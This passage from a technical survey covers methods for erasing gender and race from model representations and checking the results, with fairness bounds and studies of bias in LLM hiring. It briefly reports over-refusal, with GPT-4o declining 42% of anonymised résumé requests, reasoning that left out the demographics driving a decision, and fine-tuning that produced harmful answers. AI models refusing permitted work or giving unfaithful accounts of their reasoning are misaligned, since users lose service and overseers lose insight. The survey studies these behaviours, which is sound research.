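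A complete reversal is the most favourable test for a method that ignores shortcuts, and real correlations rarely change that much. The environments were also built to differ. Grunenwald and colleagues note that earlier studies found little benefit from IRM with natural environments, such as text genres, and more when researchers constructed environments that differed in a known bias. They also report that IRM reduced reliance on the link between gender and profession in Bias in Bios, but that λ needs careful tuning when the shortcut carries real meaning, as actors' names do in film texts.

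In these experiments, IRM trained only a linear classifier on a frozen encoder. The encoder's vectors did not change, so a probe could recover the shortcut as easily as before.

The evidence from small datasets is discouraging for group DRO. Delzer and Bender compared it with methods that use explanations of a model's decisions to correct the model, and the explanation-based methods generally did better on images. Group DRO needs group labels, and its settings were hard to choose reliably because the validation data contained so few examples from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender also point to earlier benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

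### Computation, tuning and retraining

An adversary adds only a small network to each training step, so most of the computation goes into finding settings that work. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used a second weight to balance accuracy against fairness when choosing a model, and ran 50 trials for each value they tried. They repeated this for each kind of text vector, with and without gender words. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, found that the results of adversarial training were scattered, with no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In that benchmark, an HSIC penalty gave the best trade-off overall.

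Kernel penalties still require a search for the penalty strength, λ. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned a separate BERT model for each penalty and each λ they tested between 0 and 128, using two of Google's AI chips per model. The penalties also compare every pair of examples in a batch, so doubling the batch size quadruples the number of comparisons. Obliviator avoids these pairwise comparisons by approximating the similarities with a few thousand random features, and used about 8 GB of memory on the biographies.

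Akbari and colleagues report these times for erasing gender from BERT's vectors on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU:

| Method | Vectors | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FaRM | – | 6–9 minutes |
| KRaM | – | 38–55 minutes |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | Ordinary | 8 minutes |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | Ordinary | 12 minutes |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | Fine-tuned | 73 minutes |
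| Obliviator, with profession labels | Fine-tuned | 98 minutes |

Obliviator takes longest to remove the last traces of gender. On ordinary vectors without profession labels, it needed 22 seconds to reduce gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but more than five minutes to reduce it from 60% to chance.

Developers who train the encoder also have to retrain it whenever they want to remove another attribute, and then check every task that uses its vectors. Those who can't change the encoder can train a small network on top of it, as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did with vectors from OpenAI's paid service. This protects only the new network's output, because anyone with access to the original vectors can still infer gender from them.

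## When the attribute is correlated with the task

Much of the accuracy lost to erasure is due to the correlation between the attribute and the task label. Obliviator reduced sentiment accuracy by less than a point on balanced tweets but by almost 15 points on skewed ones. In skewed data, the features that predict the task label also predict the attribute, so removing information about the attribute also removes information about the label.

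Suppose a dataset contains 450 male surgeons, 50 female surgeons, 50 male nurses and 450 female nurses, and each person's representation has two coordinates. The first, p, is +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. The second, g, is +1 for men and −1 for women. Deleting g would leave profession intact, but a probe could still predict gender from p, which averages +0.8 for men and −0.8 for women.

A linear eraser also has to equalise those averages. The men's average vector minus the women's is (1.6, 2), so the eraser deletes that direction, leaving only p − 0.8g.

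| Group | Share of dataset | p − 0.8g |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 45% | 0.2 |
| Female surgeons | 5% | 1.8 |
| Male nurses | 5% | −1.8 |
| Female nurses | 45% | −0.2 |

Both genders now average zero. But male surgeons and female nurses, who make up 90% of the dataset, are 0.4 apart, compared with 2 apart on p alone. A little noise would make them hard to tell apart. If each profession had equal numbers of men and women, the eraser would have deleted only g.

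Invariance training has the same difficulty when the goal is a representation fully independent of gender. Because profession is correlated with gender, the encoder can't bring the penalty to zero without losing some information about profession.

### A lower bound on the errors

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculated the minimum accuracy a classifier must lose to satisfy demographic parity. Suppose 70% of men and 30% of women have a label, and a classifier gives that label to the same share q of each group.

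1. Each wrong prediction changes the number of people with the label by one. The share of men with wrong predictions is therefore at least |0.7 − q|, and the share of women at least |q − 0.3|.
2. These two distances add up to at least 0.4, whatever q is.

In general, the two error rates sum to at least the difference between the groups' true label rates:

error for men + error for women ≥ |P(Y = 1 | man) − P(Y = 1 | woman)|

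If the groups are equally large, the average error is at least 20%. With q = 0.5, even a classifier given everyone's true label must misclassify 20% of each group. With q = 0.3, it can classify every woman correctly but must misclassify 40% of men. If men made up only 10% of the population, the overall error with q = 0.3 would be 4%, and a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the harm to men.

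Requiring only approximate parity weakens the bound. If the shares of men and women who receive the label may differ by up to 0.1, the error rates must sum to at least 0.3.

The bound applies to every algorithm that achieves demographic parity, including any classifier that uses a representation fully independent of gender. It doesn't apply to equalised odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies, or to linear guardedness. In the table above, the rule "surgeon if p − 0.8g is above zero" labels everyone correctly, although men and women have the same average.

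Zhao and Gordon also trained a network against an adversary on census data from 1994. The task was to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Difference in positive predictions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 |
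| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 |

Most of the improvement in parity added little error. Raising the weight further, from 5 to 50, narrowed the difference by only 0.4 points and added 3.5 points of error. The bound explains little of this increase. Even for exact parity, it requires only that the error rates sum to at least 19.7%, and their sum was already well above that without an adversary.

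A general bound can therefore be far below the errors that a classifier must make on a real dataset. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) instead estimates the best achievable trade-off for particular datasets, and recommends comparing methods with that limit as well as with each other.

### Probes that learn the task

Zhao and Gordon's bound applies even to a perfect removal method. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that methods built on probes do further, avoidable damage. INLP deletes the direction that a gender probe uses, and adversarial training hides whatever the adversary uses. Both methods assume that the probe or adversary relies on gender features.

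Kumar and colleagues prove that it often doesn't, even under conditions that favour it:

- The representation keeps task features and attribute features in separate coordinates.
- The attribute features alone are enough for a linear probe to classify everyone correctly.
- For the people closest to that probe's decision boundary, the task features also predict the attribute.
- The encoder is frozen, and training maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest person. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on separable data.

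The third condition involves the correlation. Suppose the vectors (p, g) are (1, 1) for male surgeons, (−1, 3) for male nurses, (1, −3) for female surgeons and (−1, −1) for female nurses. A probe that uses g alone classifies everyone's gender correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights p and g equally is also always correct, but its margin is 1.41. Training therefore produces the second probe, even though using profession doesn't improve accuracy.

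INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1). Male surgeons and female nurses both move to (0, 0), so no classifier can tell them apart. Male nurses move to (−2, 2) and female surgeons to (2, −2), so a classifier can still predict their gender. A second round removes the direction (1, −1) too, which moves every point to (0, 0).

Kumar and colleagues prove that the first round of INLP damages the task features in a way that later rounds can't repair, and that enough rounds can shrink every vector to zero. They also show that in adversarial training, the adversary can be equally inaccurate on two encoders even though only one has removed the gender information. The encoder that keeps some gender information can have a larger margin on the task, so under further assumptions it scores better on the training objective.

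Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without these assumptions. They first trained a "clean" classifier on examples that all had the same attribute value, so that it had no reason to use the attribute. A good removal method should not change this classifier's predictions. They varied how often the task label and the attribute agreed, from 50% (no correlation) to 99%, and applied INLP for 20 rounds.

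| Data | Task | Attribute | Accuracy after INLP, with any correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | About 50%, a random guess |
| Tweets | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Tweets | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60% |
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50% |

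Stopping INLP early doesn't necessarily help. On the synthetic text with 80% agreement, accuracy began to fall after about seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than it did before INLP.

Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier fixed in these tests, so refitting it might recover some of the lost accuracy. Still, accuracy fell even though the classifier had not used the erased property. This undermines a common experiment in which researchers erase a property and take any drop in accuracy as proof that the model used it.

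For adversarial training, they measured reliance on the attribute with a spuriousness score. It compares accuracy on the people who don't fit the correlation with that of a clean classifier:

score = |1 − (accuracy on those people / clean classifier's accuracy on them)|

In the earlier invented example, the classifier correctly labeled 62% of the female surgeons and male nurses. If a clean classifier correctly labeled 90% of them, the score would be 0.31.

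On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero. On both sets of tweets it made no significant difference, and on the synthetic text it made the model rely on sentence length, which ordinary training didn't do. When Kumar and colleagues started from a clean MultiNLI classifier, adversarial training raised its score.

The adversary's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped falling at about the percentage of examples on which the two labels agreed. If profession and gender agree for 90% of people, profession alone predicts gender with 90% accuracy, so a probe would still reach 90% even if gender's own features were removed perfectly. But a probe accuracy of 90% doesn't show that they were removed, because a representation that still encodes gender can give the same result.

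### Preserving the covariance with the task label

LEACE uses covariances instead of a trained probe, but it still deletes any information about profession that lies along the gender direction. Holstege and colleagues measured this loss on a version of Bias in Bios where the task is to decide whether someone is a professor. When 90% of the biographies were of male professors or of women in other jobs, LEACE kept 7% of the squared norm of the covariance between the representation X and the profession label Y. SAL, which uses an orthogonal projection, kept 0.1%.

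Their method, SPLICE, adds a second condition to the one that LEACE meets:

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

The second condition keeps the vectors' covariance with the task label exactly as it was. SPLICE is the smallest edit that meets both:

1. Whiten the vectors, as LEACE does.
2. Send the directions that covary with Z to zero. Leave unchanged the directions that covary with Y, and all directions at right angles to both.
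3. Unwhiten.

The formula for P is W⁻¹V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW, where the columns of V span the directions that step 2 leaves unchanged and the columns of U span all directions orthogonal to WΣ_XZ. Fitting SPLICE requires both task and attribute labels. The method fails if a whitened direction covaries with Z and Y in exactly the same way, because the two conditions then contradict each other.

In the first example of this section, the two erasers give these vectors:

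| Group | Original (p, g) | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| Female surgeons | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) | (5, 4) |
| Male nurses | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) | (−5, −4) |
| Female nurses | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.56, −0.44) |

Both erasers compute p − 0.8g and multiply it by a fixed vector, so they keep the same information. More generally, Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, an invertible linear map turns one set of edited vectors into the other. A linear classifier can absorb that map into its weights, so refitting it without regularisation, using a loss with a single minimum, gives exactly the same predictions after SPLICE, LEACE or SAL.

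The choice of projection matters in two cases. The first is when developers refit the classifier with a penalty on large weights, because it needs large weights to separate surgeons at 0.2 from nurses at −0.2. The second is when they leave the classifier or the rest of the network unchanged, as they usually do with a language model.

SPLICE preserves the covariance but makes a larger edit than LEACE. The average squared change in the example is 4.6 for SPLICE and 1.6 for LEACE. Neither eraser hides gender among surgeons, since men and women in that profession still have different vectors. The method of He and colleagues, which equalises averages within each profession, would delete only g here and keep all of p. A probe could then predict gender exactly as well as it could from profession alone.

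### SPLICE on biographies and language models

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the professor task, erased gender from its last layer and refitted a regularised classifier. They varied the share of examples in which the professor and male labels matched from 50% to 90%, and tested on data where the two were uncorrelated. As the correlation rose, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL in overall and worst-group accuracy. When they made the regularisation very weak, the differences disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

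The advantage also disappeared on the full dataset with all 28 professions, where the link with gender is weaker.

| Method | Accuracy, classifier unchanged | Gap, classifier unchanged | Accuracy, refitted | Gap, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 81.3% | 0.142 | 81.6% | 0.142 |
| SAL | 78.4% | 0.133 | 81.5% | 0.129 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 0.121 | 81.6% | 0.131 |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 0.124 | 81.6% | 0.133 |

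SPLICE made a clearer difference in language models. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models openings such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which was high for "plumber", and a factual score, which was high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to remove the effect of stereotypes on the models' predictions while keeping the effect of factual gender.

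The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score rises by one unit. A value of 1 means the score has no effect.

| Model | Score | No erasure | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Fact | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
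| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three erasers removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept the most factual information, but it strengthened the factual effect well beyond its original size in both Llama 2 models, so preserving a covariance evidently doesn't preserve a model's behaviour. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of the 7B model, the factual effect rose to 78.17.

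On another test, models had to work out which of two professions a pronoun referred to. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of three Llama models, but did worse as the edit covered more layers. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when preserving the covariance beats LEACE.

### Allowing the representation to depend on the attribute

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, question whether the representation has to be independent of Z. They want predictions that stay useful when the correlation between Y and Z changes. They first break that correlation in the training data by weighting each example by P(Y)/P(Y | Z). In the invented dataset, each female surgeon gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each male surgeon 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so the two groups count equally.

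They then compare two conditions on a representation r(X), both measured in the reweighted data:

- Joint independence: (Y, r(X)) ⊥ Z. The representation has the same distribution for men and women within each profession.
- The uncorrelating property: Y ⊥ Z | r(X). For anyone who knows r(X), learning the person's gender doesn't help to predict the profession.

The second condition is weaker because r(X) may reveal gender. Puli and colleagues prove that it still guarantees predictions at least as good as those made without X, however the correlation changes. In their setting, counterfactual invariance implies joint independence, so counterfactual invariance is more restrictive.

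Their proof that a representation meeting the weaker condition can predict better uses an artificial case, which we can illustrate with a medical example. Half of all patients have a disease, regardless of sex. A blood test matches the true diagnosis for 90% of women, but its result is random for men. The best representation contains the test result and the patient's sex, so a doctor can trust the test for women and ignore it for men. This gives 70% accuracy if half of the patients are women.

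A jointly independent representation has to relate to the diagnosis in the same way for both sexes. Nothing in the data predicts the diagnosis for men, so the representation can't predict it for women either, and accuracy falls to 50%.

The better representation reveals everyone's sex, so it would not help the hospitals that want to hide an attribute. It can also produce unequal treatment. The predicted probability of disease is 90% or 10% for women but always 50% for men, so a clinic that treats only patients with a predicted probability above 80% would never treat a man. The same pattern would arise in hiring if biographies were less informative about one gender.

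Puli and colleagues didn't test this advantage on real data. Their training method, NuRD, enforces joint independence because training with the weaker condition can get stuck on representations that predict nothing. They tested NuRD on chest X-rays from two hospital datasets, reversing the link between dataset and pneumonia in the test data. With the image's border pixels as the attribute, NuRD raised accuracy from 37% to 61%. On data like the training set, NuRD's accuracy was 75%, compared with 89% for ordinary training.

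### Matching the attribute's estimated effect

So far, each method treats the attribute as something to remove. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, instead let the classifier use each attribute as much as the attribute affects the true label. Their method, AutoACER, has two stages:

1. Estimate the attribute's average causal effect on the label, written TE. This is the expected change in Y if somebody changed the attribute.
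2. Train the classifier with an added penalty, (f(x) − f(x′) − TE)², where x′ is a copy of x with the attribute changed.

Suppose the probability of "surgeon" is 0.8 for a biography with "he" and 0.5 for its copy with "she". If TE is zero, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09, and the method reduces to training on matched pairs. If TE is 0.2, the penalty is only (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01, and training leaves most of the difference in place.

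The method's main weakness is its estimate of the attribute's effect on the label. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma prove that an analyst can identify this effect from data if the label depends only on the observed input, as when annotators read a text and label it, and the analyst can generate inputs with the attribute changed. Observational data are enough if the dataset records every attribute that affects the label. If it omits one, the estimate can be wrong.

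They also prove that the estimates need only rank spurious attributes below genuine ones. The proof covers a simplified linear classifier with a penalty on each attribute's weights proportional to 1/|TE|. The matching penalty above is more sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the true effect of gender is zero and the estimate is 0.1, training rewards a 10-point difference between men and women. Even so, AutoACER reduced reliance on spurious attributes more than earlier methods did in tests on synthetic text, altered images of digits and tweets, especially when the correlation was strong.

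A correct estimate can also preserve discrimination. If recruiters gave women lower suitability scores because they were women, gender did affect the label, and AutoACER would train the classifier to lower women's scores by the same amount.

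## Removing gender and race from a language model in use

An eraser such as LEACE can edit one vector per biography just before a classifier uses it. A language model that screens applicants or writes text instead computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, and each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. A "she" at the top of a résumé can therefore leave traces in thousands of vectors. Retraining a model with tens of billions of parameters is expensive, so developers often edit these vectors while the model runs.

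Erasing gender at one layer may achieve little, because later layers can rebuild it. In the earlier example with men at +1 or −1 and women at 0, both groups average 0. If the next layer computes the absolute value, every man ends up at 1 and every woman stays at 0, so the averages differ again.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites several studies of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for parts that researchers switched off. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example from Ouro, a model that passes its vectors through the same layers several times. Removing one concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 correct answers intact, but removing ten directions left only 6. The next pass could apparently rebuild the one direction but not all ten.

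### Erasing at every layer

*LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases an attribute at every layer in turn. The developer fits an eraser to the first layer's vectors, edits them, and passes the edited vectors to the second layer. The developer then fits the second eraser to what that layer receives, and so on to the last layer. Erasers fitted to the unedited model could miss differences that appear only after earlier edits.

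Fitting requires labels for individual tokens. Storing every vector between steps took up to 500 GB in the experiments. Recomputing the vectors avoids this storage, but computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing on part of speech (noun, verb and so on), using labels from a separate program. The table shows each model's error in predicting text after scrubbing, in bits per byte. The last column gives the error of a baseline that uses only how often each token occurs.

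| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions did little harm, so the damage came from the specific directions LEACE removed. The damage was severe enough that, after scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than the frequency baseline. SAL did more damage in every model, which suggests that part of its effect came from removing unrelated information. INLP removes so many directions that, according to Belrose and colleagues, using it at several layers makes a model output gibberish.

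Almost every word depends on grammar, so removing gender should harm the model's performance much less than removing grammatical information. Belrose and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest trying narrower attributes next.

### Hiring decisions with realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested an edit that removes race and gender on hiring decisions. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology, changed only the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a long statement on fair hiring. The results are averages over the four instructions.

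With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B selected Black candidates for interview at a rate 11 points higher than White candidates with the same résumé. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates, and the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

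Meta's page praises diversity, which might have explained the direction. But the gaps persisted after Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's demographic details changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

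### Setting race and gender to a neutral value

Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open models with a method called affine concept editing:

1. Run the model on synthetic scenarios with known race and gender. At each layer, average the vectors for each group over all tokens.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
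3. Project both averages onto u and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model processes a résumé, replace each vector v with v − (v·u − b)u. Do this for race and for gender, at every token and every layer.

Suppose the vectors average 3 along the race direction for White candidates and 1 for Black candidates. The midpoint is 2, so the edit moves vectors at 3.4 and 0.7 to 2. Deleting the direction would move both to 0, which is typical of neither group. In early trials, deletion left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

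The edit is a fitted eraser, so it needs labels for the synthetic scenarios but not for any applicant.

It doesn't guarantee linear guardedness, however, because the division in step 2 can make u point in a different direction from the difference between the averages. If the averages differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, u points along (1, 1). Removing that direction still leaves a difference of (0.5, −0.5) between the averages. Karvonen and Marks wanted equal decisions and did not try to remove every trace of race and gender.

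The edit reduced the gaps in decisions to under 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. It also reduced a gap that appeared when anonymised résumés mentioned a historically Black college, although the directions came from scenarios that didn't use colleges as signals.

The side effects varied by model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are for realistic prompts.

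| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changed interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain all of the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If the groups are the same size, closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate to match the higher one raises the average by only 6 points. The edit must also have raised this model's interview rate for candidates in general. With the simple prompts, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

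### Newer models and hidden differences

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found a similar gender gap in Japanese. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 60 résumés under twelve pairs of male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference.

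The direction of the bias is less settled. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. But *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models and found that the direction had reversed between model generations. An edit that gives everyone the same value for gender or race therefore has an advantage over one that pushes decisions towards a particular group, because the developer doesn't need to know which group the model favours.

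Other studies test whether a model that treats groups equally still holds information that could change its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or White people. Approval rates showed no racial gap, but the average difference between the two groups' vectors inside the model grew from layer to layer until just before the end.

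Adding this difference back at sensitive middle layers reversed nearly all decisions in some tests. In Gemma-3, shifting White applicants' vectors towards those of Black applicants changed decisions much more than the opposite shift, while in Qwen2.5 the reverse was true. Tripathy and Buckmann added up to 40 times the average difference, so the reversals show how the models can respond to a large shift but are weaker evidence of how they handle ordinary applications.

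Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, adapted Karvonen and Marks's hiring task for smaller models. They found a direction for expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by beginners. Pushing Llama-3-8B's vectors away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. A model could represent users from one demographic group as more expert than users from another even when its outputs didn't differ between the groups. An edit to only the race and gender directions might miss this difference in perceived competence.

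### Letting a person choose what to switch off

SHIFT, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, relies on a person's judgement instead of attribute labels. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as female-associated language. SHIFT has four steps:

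1. Estimate how much the classifier's predictions would change if each feature were zero, and keep the most influential features.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

Marks and colleagues tested this on an extreme version of Bias in Bios in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Because the gender and profession labels are identical, LEACE would erase the difference between professions along with gender, and SPLICE would fail too.

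The classifier used vectors from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 influential features irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The third column shows how often it predicted "professor" for men and "nurse" for women, where 50% means no reliance on gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
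|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels, and with retraining, SHIFT performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The approach failed with individual neurons because almost none were interpretable. Even with autoencoders, the features didn't capture 1–15% of the variance in the vectors, so nobody could inspect that part.

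Larger models are harder to inspect by hand. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model as the judge for Gemma-2-2B. Scores before and after the judge's filtering correlated at 0.81, so the filter changed the results only moderately. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rival method that uses fewer features and much less computing time on Bias in Bios. *Aligned Training* (2026) compares autoencoders using a benchmark adapted from SHIFT.

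Switching off features to reduce one bias can increase another. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked Gemma-2-9B to match professions with genders, races and levels of education. Switching off the features that most affected its answers reduced gender stereotyping by 6.1% and racial stereotyping by 34.2%, with little effect on how well it recognised the gender or race of names. The same approach increased education bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" whatever the profession required. *GKnow* (2026) reports that switching off gender-related neurons made a model less likely to produce personal pronouns.

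Some attributes may not separate into features. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders to study the racial difference in Gemma-3 but couldn't trace it to specific features.

### Removing a direction only during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to stop a model from learning an unwanted association. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) describe and test the method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. The developer finds directions for the unwanted concept with principal components or a sparse autoencoder, and removes them from the model's vectors throughout fine-tuning. The finished model runs without the edit.

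A simple layer that computes Wh shows why this can work. The gradient for the weights W is proportional to the input h. If h has no component along the gender direction u, ordinary training leaves Wu unchanged, so the layer learns no new use of gender. Any use it made of gender before fine-tuning also remains in W and can return once the edit stops.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared methods on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A good method should keep the coding behaviour and prevent the harmful answers.

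| Method | Harmful answers | Insecure code written |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

They object that CAFT deletes information the model may need for the task, when the aim is only to prevent new reliance on it. Their own method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once, finds the strongest direction of change in the weights, then starts again and removes that direction from every training step.

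GRASP needs no labels, but the theory behind it assumes that the original model assigns a low probability to the unwanted association. A model trained on web text already associates nurses with women, so GRASP might not detect that association. None of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' tests involves gender.

They also compared removing one direction during training with removing it while the model runs. A smaller model had learned to give bad medical advice, and 2.7% of its answers to general questions were harmful. Removal during training reduced this to 1.3%, and removal at run time to 0.3%. But the run-time edit also made the model refuse 65 of 800 questions and lowered its score on the medical task from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5. Removal during training raised that score to 2.85.

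CAFT was less successful at removing the traces that training on a narrow topic leaves in a model's vectors. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that it reduced the traces modestly, but substantial ones remained in every model.

### Cost, access and side effects

Run-time edits add little computation to each query. For a vector with 5,000 coordinates, setting the race and gender components takes about 40,000 arithmetic operations, while a typical layer performs hundreds of millions. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes how to build linear edits into the weights, which removes the extra computation.

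| Method | What identifies the attribute | Trains the model | Extra work per query | Reported side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept scrubbing | Labels for tokens | No | Small edit at every token and layer | Much worse text prediction after removing part of speech |
| Affine concept editing | Labelled synthetic scenarios | No | Small edit at every token and layer | MMLU down 0.1–3.7 points, changed interview rates |
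| SHIFT | A person's judgement of features | Optional | Switching off the chosen features | More education bias in a similar method |
| CAFT | Labelled directions or features | Yes | None | Task score down 7–9 points |

All four methods require access to the model's weights or internal vectors, and SHIFT also needs sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train. Consistency training needs the weights too, but it changes a model's answers without finding a direction. A company that uses Claude or GPT through a paid service can usually change only the prompt and the résumé.

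For such a company, deleting names is the most promising option. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' study, it removed nearly all of the gender gap, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests because the placeholder for the name conflicted with its safety filter. Other cues to gender or race can also remain. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) finds demographic differences in how models score anonymised résumés, and Karvonen and Marks found such differences when the cue was the applicant's college.

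## Testing whether the attribute is gone

An edited model can still pick up gender from cues in the input or from traces in other layers, so a developer has to test it before relying on it. A sensible order starts with the representation and ends with the decisions:

1. Set aside biographies with known gender and profession that neither the eraser nor the classifier has seen. Include equal numbers of men and women in each profession.
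2. Train new probes for gender on part of this sample, at least one linear and one nonlinear. Test them on the rest and compare their accuracy with always guessing the more common gender (the majority-class rate).
3. Check that the edited vectors still support the control tasks, such as predicting the profession.
4. Swap the gender in real biographies and count the predictions that change.
5. Compute worst-group accuracy and the true-positive-rate gaps.
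6. Repeat the tests on data where gender and profession correlate differently.

### What a probe can miss

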